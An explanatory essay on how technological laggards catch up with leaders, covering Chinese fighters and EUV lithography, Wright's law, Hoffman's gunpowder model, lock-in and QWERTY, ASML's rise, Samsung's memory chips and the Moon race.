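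The United States keeps building advanced fighters while China tries to catch up. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that the American company Lockheed Martin builds 156 F-35s a year. Its chief executive, James Taiclet, told investors in January 2025 that he did not believe China's J-20 was the F-35's equal. He has an interest in saying so, but no public evidence from combat contradicts him. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revealed from Space* (2026) reports that J. Michael Dahm, a retired naval intelligence officer, estimates from satellite images that China has added 8 million square feet of aircraft factory space since 2021 and could have the world's largest fighter force by 2029.

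The Gillis' own theory helps explain the change. If know-how comes from practice, a country that builds over 100 stealth fighters a year will gain it. Andrea Gilli also warned in 2019 that engineers quickly lose such experience when they stop using it, and the United States had already closed the F-22 production line.

Photographs and videos of two new Chinese combat aircraft appeared in December 2024. Western analysts call them the J-36, which has three engines, and the J-50, which has two. Neither has a tail, and RUSI thinks both are probably still prototypes. The American F-47, meant for a similar role, is also still in development. China had no finished American aircraft of this kind to copy, so the two aircraft are evidence that it can now produce advanced designs of its own, though not yet that it can make them work as well as American ones.

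The barrier seems to have delayed China by one or two decades without stopping it. The Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, and that claim has held up well. Their broader suggestion that American superiority was safe for the foreseeable future looks much weaker, at least in fighters. Outsiders could predict some of this. In *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science, Technology*, Cheung (2011) expected the J-20 to enter service in another five to ten years, and it took six.

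### Can cheap weapons get round the barrier?

A country that cannot build aircraft as good as its rival's may be able to destroy or evade them with something simpler. Farley noted that many industrial countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles, so whether they do is largely a matter of choice. A long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion.

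Mauro Gilli accepted that such weapons are often far cheaper than their targets, but asked why China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines if missiles were enough. One reason is that missiles can keep an enemy away from a coast but cannot patrol a distant sea. A laggard can do without many of the leader's weapons only if it wants to block the leader rather than replace it. China may be trying to combine the two approaches. *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Peck, 2026) quotes an observer who thinks Chinese strategists see stealth as a problem they can manage with large numbers and networks of sensors. If they are wrong, that confidence could make a war over Taiwan more likely.

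The Gillis were less accurate about drones. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost disappeared, because drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and harder to build than people thought. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) had also predicted that air defences would keep drones from being decisive in wars between states. By 2025 Russia was firing hundreds of small attack drones and decoys at Ukraine alongside its missiles, which made the missiles much harder to intercept. Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy at least seven Russian bombers at their bases.

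These small drones are closer to cheap cruise missiles than to the reusable drones that dominated the earlier debate. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that weak powers can now get precise weapons much more easily, and that many of these weapons are cheap enough to use in large numbers. Stronger powers can also copy weaker ones. The United States modelled its LUCAS attack drone on Iran's Shahed-136 and first used it in combat against Iran on 28 February 2026, according to QOSHE's *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026).

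Cheap weapons have so far been better at raising an enemy's costs than at taking control of the air. *How Iran's Missiles Exposed the Achilles' Heel of American Power* (From Balloons to Drones) argues that Iran made the 2026 war unsustainably expensive for its opponents but did not defeat American or Israeli air power. Russia has never gained air superiority over Ukraine. Some of its most effective cheap weapons there are old bombs fitted with wings and guidance, which it needs modern Su-34 jets to drop.

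An article in War on the Rocks predicts that slow propeller drones will lose much of their value if lasers become a reliable defence and faster jet-powered drones become cheap. Countries that had used propeller drones to avoid the difficulty of copying advanced weapons would then need large numbers of small jet engines, which are harder to make.

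## What makes a lead grow by itself?

A lead can grow by itself when being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. A firm that has built more aircraft than its rival can build the next one more cheaply, so it wins more orders and gains more experience. People who expect AI systems to speed up AI research have a similar feedback in mind. Other leads last because the leader is richer, as Britain was in the naval race, or because the side behind loses the will to compete.

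### Learning by doing

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aircraft cost to build. The cost of each aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law and write it as

c = c₀ (z/z₀)^−α

Here z is the number a firm has built since it started, c is the cost of building one more, and c₀ is the value of c when z was z₀. The learning rate is the percentage by which c falls each time z doubles, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives as 1 − 2^−α. For Wright's aircraft it was about 20%, so α was about 0.32.

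Suppose a leader has built eight times as many machines as a laggard, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%. Eight times is three doublings, so the leader's unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of the laggard's, or about half. The leader can charge less than the laggard's cost and still make a profit.

Whether the lead then grows depends on who gets the new orders. Suppose the leader has built 800 machines, the laggard has built 100, and customers buy 200 a year. If the leader takes every order, its unit cost falls from 51% of the laggard's to 39% after five years. If it keeps taking eight orders out of nine, the ratio stays at 51%. If the two firms share the orders equally, the advantage fades.

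| Years of equal output | Leader's total | Laggard's total | Leader's unit cost as a share of laggard's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100 | 51% |
| 1 | 900 | 200 | 62% |
| 5 | 1,300 | 600 | 78% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 2,100 | 91% |

Spillovers, the knowledge that rivals gain without paying its full cost, shrink the advantage faster. If the laggard could learn from half of the leader's first 800 machines as well as from its own 100, it would have the experience of having built 500. The leader's unit cost would then be 86% of the laggard's from the start. So learning by doing protects a leader best when customers favour the cheaper supplier and the know-how is tacit.

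It is hard to prove that producing more cuts costs. If output grows by a steady percentage each year and costs also fall steadily, the figures will fit Wright's law even if production has no effect on cost. Total output usually grows smoothly, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), so forecasts based on output and forecasts based on the date come out much the same. If costs fall with time for everyone, the leader's larger output gives it no cost advantage over the side behind.

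Savings from research can also be mistaken for savings from production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that this happens when a curve is fitted only to costs and output. A measured learning rate of 20% therefore probably includes some savings that a laggard could get by paying for research instead of building thousands of machines.

### Gunpowder and the European tournament

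Gunpowder weapons originated in China, and armies in East Asia, South Asia and the Ottoman Empire used them expertly, but by the eighteenth century Europeans were well ahead. In *The politics and economics of Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that western European rulers competed in a way that led them to keep spending heavily on gunpowder weapons, and that they learned by using them. Historians have often credited competition among Europe's many states, but he thinks competition alone cannot explain the lead.

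Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) describes Hoffman's model as a contest in which a ruler who spends more on fighting is more likely to win. In its simplest form, two rulers want a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. If they put in efforts z₁ and z₂, the first wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂). Each unit of effort costs them c₁ and c₂, which depend on how easily each can raise taxes and soldiers. Each also pays a fixed cost b to have an army or navy at all. When both choose their best level of effort,

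total effort = P / (c₁ + c₂)

first ruler's expected gain = P × [c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)]² − b

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If a unit of effort costs each ruler 1, their total effort is 50 and each expects to gain 15, so both fight. If it costs the second ruler 3, that ruler would expect to lose 3.75 by fighting and stays out, so there is no war for anyone to learn from.

The learning comes from the total effort. Each campaign gives gunmakers, shipbuilders and officers another chance to find something that works better, and they build on it in the next war. Rapid improvement therefore needs a valuable prize, a low fixed cost, rivals who can raise money about equally easily, and wars in which gunpowder is useful.

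China often lacked these conditions. According to a review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he argues that Chinese governments collected little tax and worried most about nomads, so they spent less on navies. Their investment in gunpowder weapons also rose and fell. The result became obvious in the nineteenth century, when China lost the Opium Wars.

No single European ruler kept the lead for long. Embargoes on weapons tended to fail, so a ruler with a better gun soon faced enemies who had it too. These spillovers kept the rivals closely matched, which in Hoffman's model keeps them fighting and spending. As a group, they moved further ahead of countries outside it.

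Prices are the best evidence for all this. The price of an English pistol fell by 83% relative to that of a spade between 1556 and 1706, according to Hoffman (2011), *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*. That is about 1.2% a year, which was very fast for the time. A spade also takes iron, wood and labour, so the comparison removes most of the effect of changes in those costs. Prices don't reflect improvements in tactics, training and supply, so they probably understate the progress.

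The longer price series come from England, France and Germany, so they show that European weapons makers kept improving but cannot on their own show that Asian makers improved more slowly. War may not have been the only cause of the improvement. General progress in metalworking would also have made guns cheaper, though it should have lowered the price of other metal goods, such as spades, as well.

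The model also assumes that rulers were eager to fight. Hoffman has to explain that eagerness separately, and according to the review he gives Christianity a large role. Guns were only part of how Europeans conquered the Americas, where disease and local allies also contributed greatly. The tournament model explains why gunpowder weapons improved so much in Europe more convincingly than it explains why Europeans came to rule so many other people.

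### Brian Arthur's model of lock-in

A leader in a market can also benefit from its customers' choices. For example, *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, notes that railways gain more from a track gauge when more of the railways they connect with use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how such benefits can lead to one product taking the whole market.

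In the model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two products, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose a product with no other users is worth 10 to buyers who naturally prefer it and 8 to the rest. Each purchase of a product adds 0.1 to its value for all later buyers.

At first all the buyers choose their favourites, and A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Someone who favours B values it at 10 + 0.1n(B) and values A at 8 + 0.1n(A), where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who already have each product. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, it is worth more even to people who favour B, so everyone picks A and its lead grows with every sale. The threshold of 20 is the strength of the preference (2) divided by the benefit from each earlier buyer (0.1).

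The gap between heads and tails in repeated coin flips eventually passes any limit, so one product is certain to win. With these numbers, that takes 441 buyers on average. Until then, a lead is as likely to shrink as to grow, and a product that is ten buyers ahead has only a 74% chance of winning.

The better product may lose, because people compare the products as they are on the day they buy. The market can still settle on A even if B would have improved a little faster with the same number of users. Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the result. In this example, to get people who prefer A to buy B, a government would have to pay each of them 4 when A was 20 buyers ahead and 12 when it was 100 ahead. Expecting A to win can make lock-in worse, since it gives people a reason to buy A now.

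These results depend on the benefit continuing to grow. If a product stopped improving after its first 15 buyers, the added value would never exceed 1.5, which is less than the 2 needed to change anyone's mind. The two products would then share the market indefinitely.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is QWERTY, the usual layout of English-language keyboards. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that it had become the standard partly by historical accident. Typists learned the layout that offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying machines with that layout, and retraining was expensive. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David thought it was arguably more efficient.

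Much of the Dvorak keyboard's reputation came from a 1944 US Navy test. Typists who retrained on it became up to 75% faster, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. But a 1956 government test found QWERTY at least as efficient, and later research found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They also found serious flaws in the Navy test. The ergonomic studies that favoured Dvorak showed an advantage of only about 2 to 6%.

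If Dvorak really had made typists 75% faster, a large employer could have retrained its staff and recovered the cost quickly. If the gain was about 5%, the world lost little by keeping QWERTY. Either way, the keyboard is weak evidence that a market can get stuck with a much worse product. It is better evidence that a product can keep its lead over a rival that is equal or slightly better. Dvorak was such a rival and made almost no headway, though nobody has shown that QWERTY won by being better. To catch up in such a market, a competitor needs a product that is better by enough to justify the trouble of switching.

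### Fewer and fewer chipmakers

Developing a new chip process costs about the same whether the maker sells a thousand chips or a billion. When this fixed cost rises faster than the market, fewer firms can recover it. Suppose chipmakers together earn $30 billion above their running costs from each generation of chips. If each firm must spend $1 billion to develop the generation and equip a factory, up to 30 firms can break even, but if that rises to $10 billion, only three can.

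Real chipmaking has followed a similar pattern. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations. One after another decided that the next generation was too expensive, including the American company GlobalFoundries in 2018. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, considers only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC as makers of such chips. TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge chips for AI, according to the research group Epoch AI.

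Customers make the concentration worse by paying far more for the newest chips. CSET's *AI Chips* estimates that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. Firms a generation behind therefore miss the most profitable sales, which fund the next generation of chips.

### How ASML left Nikon and Canon behind

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. The Dutch company ASML now has about 90% of the market for lithography machines and is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

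ASML started far behind. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) recounts how the electronics company Philips set it up in 1984 as a joint venture. ASML's first machine leaked oil and failed commercially, and an industry executive told its staff that the race was already over. Its first success, in 1991, was a machine that was less precise than its rival Nikon's but easier to repair. In the mid-1990s two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, still led the world in sales.

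ASML overtook its rivals with machines that used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV. When the industry needed to print finer lines around 2000, Nikon tried a shorter wavelength, which required lenses made of a brittle crystal, and abandoned the attempt in 2005. On the advice of a TSMC researcher, ASML kept the old wavelength and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the focus, a method called immersion. It also built machines that measured one wafer while printing another. By 2005 ASML had 53% of the market and could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon's equivalent sold for $30 million.

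These profits mattered because EUV was becoming extremely expensive. An EUV machine produces light by hitting 50,000 drops of molten tin a second with a laser. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum between nearly flawless mirrors. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that ASML and Nikon were quoting prices of $15–20 million for a machine in 2001, but the first preproduction system, in 2010, cost $120 million. Canon had dropped out by 2009, and Nikon stopped developing its own machine in 2011.

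Even ASML ran short of money, and in 2012 it sold 23% of its shares to its biggest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, who committed about $6 billion. Products containing chips made with EUV first went on sale in 2019. By then Nikon could hardly have raised money in the same way, because its best potential backers had already invested in ASML.

Rising costs explain why only one company was left, but politics helped decide which one. In 1997 Intel led the creation of EUV LLC, a consortium that paid American national laboratories $250 million for EUV research. The US government kept Nikon and Canon out because it feared Japanese competition. ASML got in two years later by promising to build an American factory and buy American parts. The consortium's former head later wrote that excluding the Japanese suppliers had prevented robust competition in EUV.

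Nikon and Canon also made mistakes. Canon had bet on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams, and both companies kept their research largely to themselves. ASML bought most of its parts from other companies and worked closely with its customers. If the consortium had admitted Nikon, the market might have ended up with a Japanese monopoly or two struggling suppliers, but probably not many healthy ones.

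### China's attempt to build the machines

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales in 2018. Chinese chipmakers can print some advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, but this is slow and wastes more chips. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

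China has responded with a large secret project. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while cameras film their desks. The government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

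Hiring the engineers partly solves the problem of tacit knowledge, and Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without them. But the Shenzhen team has struggled to find or build mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* adds that China would have to replace a network of more than 5,000 specialised suppliers.

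Chinese companies are closer with DUV. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun making immersion machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a 2026 report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. ASML makes 130 a year, compared with Aishengna's five, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), so for now ASML is gaining experience about 26 times as fast. In November another Shanghai company, SMEE, said it now bought more than 90% of the key components for its chip-printing machines in China (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026).

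In autumn 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, but a commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts. Experts quoted in The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected the announcement was meant partly to attract investors and to persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless.

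A senior Zeiss manager put China's lag in EUV lithography at about fifteen years in September, according to the German report *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put it at ten to fifteen in late November, according to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Both companies would like customers and governments to think their lead is safe, but the light source gives their estimates some support. ASML's early EUV machines had sources that delivered up to 11 watts in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, which would make the lag about fourteen years. The gap in light sources may be wider, because Langdao seems to measure the light before the mirrors absorb some of it.

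China is fourteen years behind ASML in EUV, but it may need less time than that to make chips with it. ASML took seven years to go from 11 watts to commercial chips, and it had to discover what would work. At that pace China would get there in about 2033, provided that its mirrors and other parts kept up. ASML will also have advanced by then. It delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026, and plans to deliver more than 80 in 2027.

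Export controls affect this feedback in both directions. They keep Chinese chipmakers from using the best machines, but they also give Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise buy from ASML. The toolmakers learn by building for those customers. Fouquet has warned that excessive restrictions could push Chinese firms to invest more in their own machines, though he has an interest in selling to China, which supplied a third of ASML's revenue in 2025.

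The Dutch government has the same worry about the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would stop ASML from selling DUV machines to China or servicing the ones already there. It formally rejected the bill in November 2026, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Banning new sales would do less immediate harm than banning servicing, because Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of Chinese factories' chips that work would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, well before Aishengna could replace the more than 300 ASML machines in China.

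## How often do laggards catch up, and how do they do it?

China's lag of about fourteen years in EUV lithography is long compared with lags in the best-known races. In the main military and space races of the Cold War, the second country usually matched the first within a year or two. Lags were much longer for third and fourth countries, and for poor countries adopting civilian technologies.

### How long the second country takes

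In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when the first and later states reached various military and space technologies. The table below compares six races between the United States and the Soviet Union in the same way.

| Achievement | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
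| ICBM test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | None | None |

The median of the five completed lags is 10 months, or 15 months if the Soviet hydrogen bomb is dated from the two-stage test of 1955.

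Other countries took longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 years after and China 19 years after. In 2003, China became the third country to put a person in orbit, 42 years after the Soviet Union. The short lags between first and second place therefore mostly reflect the willingness of two superpowers to spend enormous sums on the same goals.

The list of firsts also leaves out a lot, including stealth fighters, where China followed the F-22 after 12 years, and EUV machines, which only one company sells. Reaching a first also doesn't mean having a useful number of something, as the missile gap showed.

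### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Economists have much larger samples for civilian technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. Later studies with more technologies give similar averages: 42 years according to Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, and 41 according to Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

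These lags start at the date of invention, so even the inventor's country has one. Comparing groups of countries shows how far behind the laggards were. The trends that Fink and colleagues fitted imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 39 years to reach advanced economies and 94 to reach developing ones. For a technology invented in 1950, the figures are about 16 and 19 years, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 55 years to about 3.

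Adopting a technology is only the first step in catching up. Comin and Mestieri separate a country's adoption lag from its intensity of use, meaning how much of the technology it uses relative to the size of its economy. Curves of that amount over time have much the same shape across countries, but a later start shifts the curve to the right and less use lowers it.

Comin and Mestieri Ferrer give an example in a 2013 draft with the same title. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships was 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers was only 11 years behind America's. But the vertical gap was larger for computers. Britain had about two and a half times as much shipping as Indonesia relative to the size of its economy, and the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

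Over two centuries, non-Western countries closed some of the gap with Western countries in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones on average. When they put both trends into a model of growth, the modelled income gap between the two groups widened 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Late adoption explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explained it in the twentieth.

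Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converge by about 4% a year within a typical technology, a rate that halves a gap in 17 years. Even so, a poor country may gain on the leaders throughout the life of each technology and still end up further behind with newer technologies than it did with older ones.

Fink and colleagues have newer data and think the divergence in use has reversed for mobile networks. The table shows some of their estimates.

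| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 years | 66% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

The 4G figure is weak evidence of catching up, because it counts the people a network covers, whether or not they use it. Mobile phones, in the row above, are at only 43%. The lags for recent inventions may also be understated. The 4G data end in 2023, so a country that had not adopted 4G by then could not appear with a lag of 20 years. The older divergence is also noisy. Among developing countries, the trend explains only about 3% of the variation in how intensively they use technologies invented before 1990.

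How long a country takes to adopt a technology seems to depend more on the technology than on the country. Taken alone, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries account for 28%. Part of the 58% reflects the date, since almost everything spreads faster now than in 1820. But Comin and colleagues found that countries that are slow to adopt one technology tend to be slow to adopt others too.

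These samples also make catching up in a race look easier than it is. They include only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, which excludes the ones that never spread. They also measure use, and a country can give everyone a mobile phone without being able to make the chips inside it. There are no comparable figures for catching up in the ability to make a technology, only case histories.

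### Memory chips and the advantage of a slump

The lead in memory chips has changed hands twice. American companies led in the 1970s, and Japanese companies overtook them in the early 1980s. The Korean company Samsung began making DRAM, the main working memory of computers, in 1983. Its first product, a 64-kilobit chip based on a design licensed from the American company Micron, came about four years after the first American chips of that capacity. By 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker.

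In 1985 memory chip prices collapsed, and Intel, which had pioneered DRAM, left the business. Samsung lost money but kept investing. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement to stop selling chips below cost, which helped prices recover as Samsung's new capacity was coming into use.

*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) explains why a slump can help a challenger. During a boom, the established firms make large profits and expand. In a downturn, the weaker ones go bankrupt, which frees equipment and engineers for others, and entering the industry costs less. A chip factory takes a couple of years to build, so one started in a slump has a good chance of opening in time for the recovery.

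This works only for a firm that can bear the losses in the meantime. Samsung belonged to a large business group with income from other industries. Stronger incumbents can also buy the bankrupt firms' assets. In 1999 two Japanese companies combined their DRAM businesses to form Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012 after prices fell sharply again. By then Samsung was the leader and could outlast its rivals.

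### Why leaders miss a change of generation

A new technology can give the laggard another chance to catch up. Korean makers of televisions and displays overtook Japanese ones when the industry moved from analogue to digital. Motorola, which invented the mobile phone, kept investing heavily in analogue phones while digital ones spread, and lost its lead to Nokia. Nokia lost its lead to Apple and Samsung when smartphones arrived.

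Lee and Malerba call this the "incumbent trap", and they point out that falling into it can be reasonable at the time. New technologies often start more expensive and less reliable than the old ones. Suppose the leader can make the old product for $60 and the laggard for $90, and either can make the new one for $80 at first. The laggard saves $10 per unit by switching, while the leader would spend $20 more. If the cost of the new product falls by a fifth each time the total made doubles, the laggard's cost drops to $64 after one doubling and about $51 after two. The leader then has to switch too, but starts at $80 unless some of the laggard's know-how has leaked.

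A laggard that switches to a new technology has to find customers while it is still learning to make the new product, when the leader can undercut it with the old one. It can survive this period if it has a protected home market or a subsidy, or if the new product does something that some buyers will pay extra for. Without any of these, it goes bankrupt even though its technology is better.

Samsung has dominated memory chips since the late 1990s, which Lee and Malerba attribute to its developing new generations itself and setting the industry's standards. They think leaders can keep their lead this way more easily where each generation builds on the last and entry is expensive. So a new generation gives the laggard a fresh start only if the leader's experience is of little use in it.

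### Choosing the Moon

The United States trailed the Soviet Union in space for several years. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 4 October 1957 and put a dog in orbit a month later. Its main advantage was a large rocket designed to carry heavy nuclear warheads. Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft weighed about 4.7 tonnes in 1961, compared with about 1.4 tonnes for the American Mercury capsule.

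After Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space programme with dramatic results that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, the country's leading rocket engineer, recommended landing people on the Moon. He reasoned that a landing would require a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union then had, so both countries would have to build a new one. Kennedy announced the goal in May.

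The American Moon rocket, the Saturn V, could lift more than 100 tonnes into orbit. A country that could lift 5 tonnes was not much closer to that than one that could lift 1.5. By choosing a distant goal, the United States turned a series of short races, which it was losing, into something like Huntington's marathon, where the larger economy had the advantage. NASA's spending peaked in the mid-1960s at more than 4% of the federal budget.

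The Soviet leaders approved their own landing programme only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. They were now the laggard, with less money and feuding designers. Valentin Glushko, the best-known maker of large rocket engines, disagreed with the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, about which fuel to use, so Korolev turned to a company that had mainly made aircraft engines. Its rocket engines were much smaller, so his Moon rocket, the N1, needed 30 of them in its first stage, while the Saturn V needed only five.

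If each engine works 99% of the time and every engine is essential, a stage with five engines works 95% of the time and one with 30 works 74%. The N1's control system was meant to shut down faulty engines and fly on with the rest. The Americans fired the whole first stage of the Saturn V on the ground, but the N1 programme never built a stand for such tests, so its engineers had to find the faults in flight. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed while the first stage was firing. The second destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before the American Moon landing, and the government cancelled the rocket in 1974.

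The Soviet N1 moon rocket might have worked eventually, since its engineers learned something from each failure. But the United States had landed people on the Moon in 1969, so by 1974 a successful N1 could only have helped the Soviet Union become the second country to do so.

A laggard can't always choose a new goal. The Moon worked for the United States because the prize was prestige, and people around the world accepted a landing as winning the race. A navy whose submarines are too noisy can't make up for it by being first at something else.

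### Spreading a technology more widely than its inventor

A country can also overtake the inventor of a technology by making more use of it, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in an interview, Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). He thinks a country's rise depends more on how well it spreads general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, across its whole economy than on whether it dominates a few new industries. The usual view emphasizes dominance, for example of cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth.

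His first example is a British process from the late 1700s that made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports, and the process did not bring Britain large monopoly profits. Its main effect on growth came only after about 1815, when other industries began using iron machinery.

The United States then did the same with machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were ahead of it in science and made very sophisticated machine tools. But American manufacturers in many industries used such tools to make standard, interchangeable parts, which raised productivity across the economy.

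Ding attributes the difference mainly to engineers. Britain trained too few, while Germany trained many but taught them mostly theory and did not connect them closely with industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act helped create public universities in every state, whose mission included the mechanical arts. The number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many set up technical courses. American industry also agreed on common standards faster than German industry did.

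The adoption studies give Ding some independent support, since differences in how intensively countries used technologies explain much of the divergence in their incomes during the twentieth century. But those studies compare rich countries with poor ones, and Britain and the United States differed much less in 1900.

Other explanations for America's rise include its huge domestic market, its plentiful land and raw materials, and its high wages, which made it worth replacing workers with machines. Germany is also hard for Ding's theory to explain, because it matched Britain's industrial output by 1914 despite its weaker links between engineers and industry. The theory may be better at explaining why the United States went so far ahead than why the two laggards caught up.

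Spreading a technology is also slow. Ding thinks a general-purpose technology can take four decades to noticeably raise national productivity. A country competing for long-run economic power can wait that long, but spreading a technology is of little help to one that fears a war in five years.

### Windows of opportunity

Lee and Malerba try to fit many such cases into one theory. They use the term "window of opportunity" for a change that gives laggards a chance to catch up, and they distinguish three kinds. A technological window opens with a new technology, and a demand window opens with a slump or a new group of customers. A policy window opens when governments change the rules or support an industry. Several can be open at once, as in Samsung's case.

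In the standard version of the theory, a laggard enters an industry with low costs, learns gradually, and overtakes the leader when a window of opportunity opens. Low wages may be enough for it to enter the industry but not to take the lead. Whether it takes the lead depends on how both it and the leader respond to the opportunity. Firms need skill and money, as well as support from their country's universities, suppliers, banks and government. The new leader may later lose its position in the same way.

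The theory also allows for leaders who stay ahead and attempts to catch up that stall. The Irish software industry, for example, began gaining on the American one but never took the lead. Lee and Malerba blame such failures on an inability to move up to more valuable products and a lack of support from the country's other institutions.

Soviet computing is a harder test, because the country fell further behind even though all three kinds of window seem to have been open. The System/360 and later the microprocessor gave the industry fresh starts, and Soviet customers wanted far more computers than they could get. The government paid for development, and Western export controls kept most foreign competitors out of the Soviet market.

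The theory can explain this as a bad response by Soviet planners and factories. But it could explain almost any failure as either a poor response or the lack of a window, while counting any success as a good response to one. Testing the theory properly would require judging a country's abilities before the window opened and then seeing what happened. An observer in 1964 might well have rated the Soviet Union highly, given its able designers and its success with bombs and rockets.

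Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, built a model that produces repeated changes of leader. They based it on mobile phones and semiconductors, two industries where a disruptive new technology had helped bring about such changes. The model shows that this explanation is consistent, but not how often it applies. Binz et al. (2020) found that the speed of early leadership changes differed significantly between four types of industry, and that the policies that helped countries catch up differed as well.

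### What separates success from failure

Successful laggards usually had much of the necessary skill before their chance came. The Soviet Union had nuclear physicists long before Hiroshima. The United States had begun developing the Saturn V's large engines before Kennedy chose the Moon. Samsung already had a working memory-chip factory when the slump of 1985 drove others out. A laggard that began building its skills only when its chance came would have had to learn within a few years, before the chance passed.

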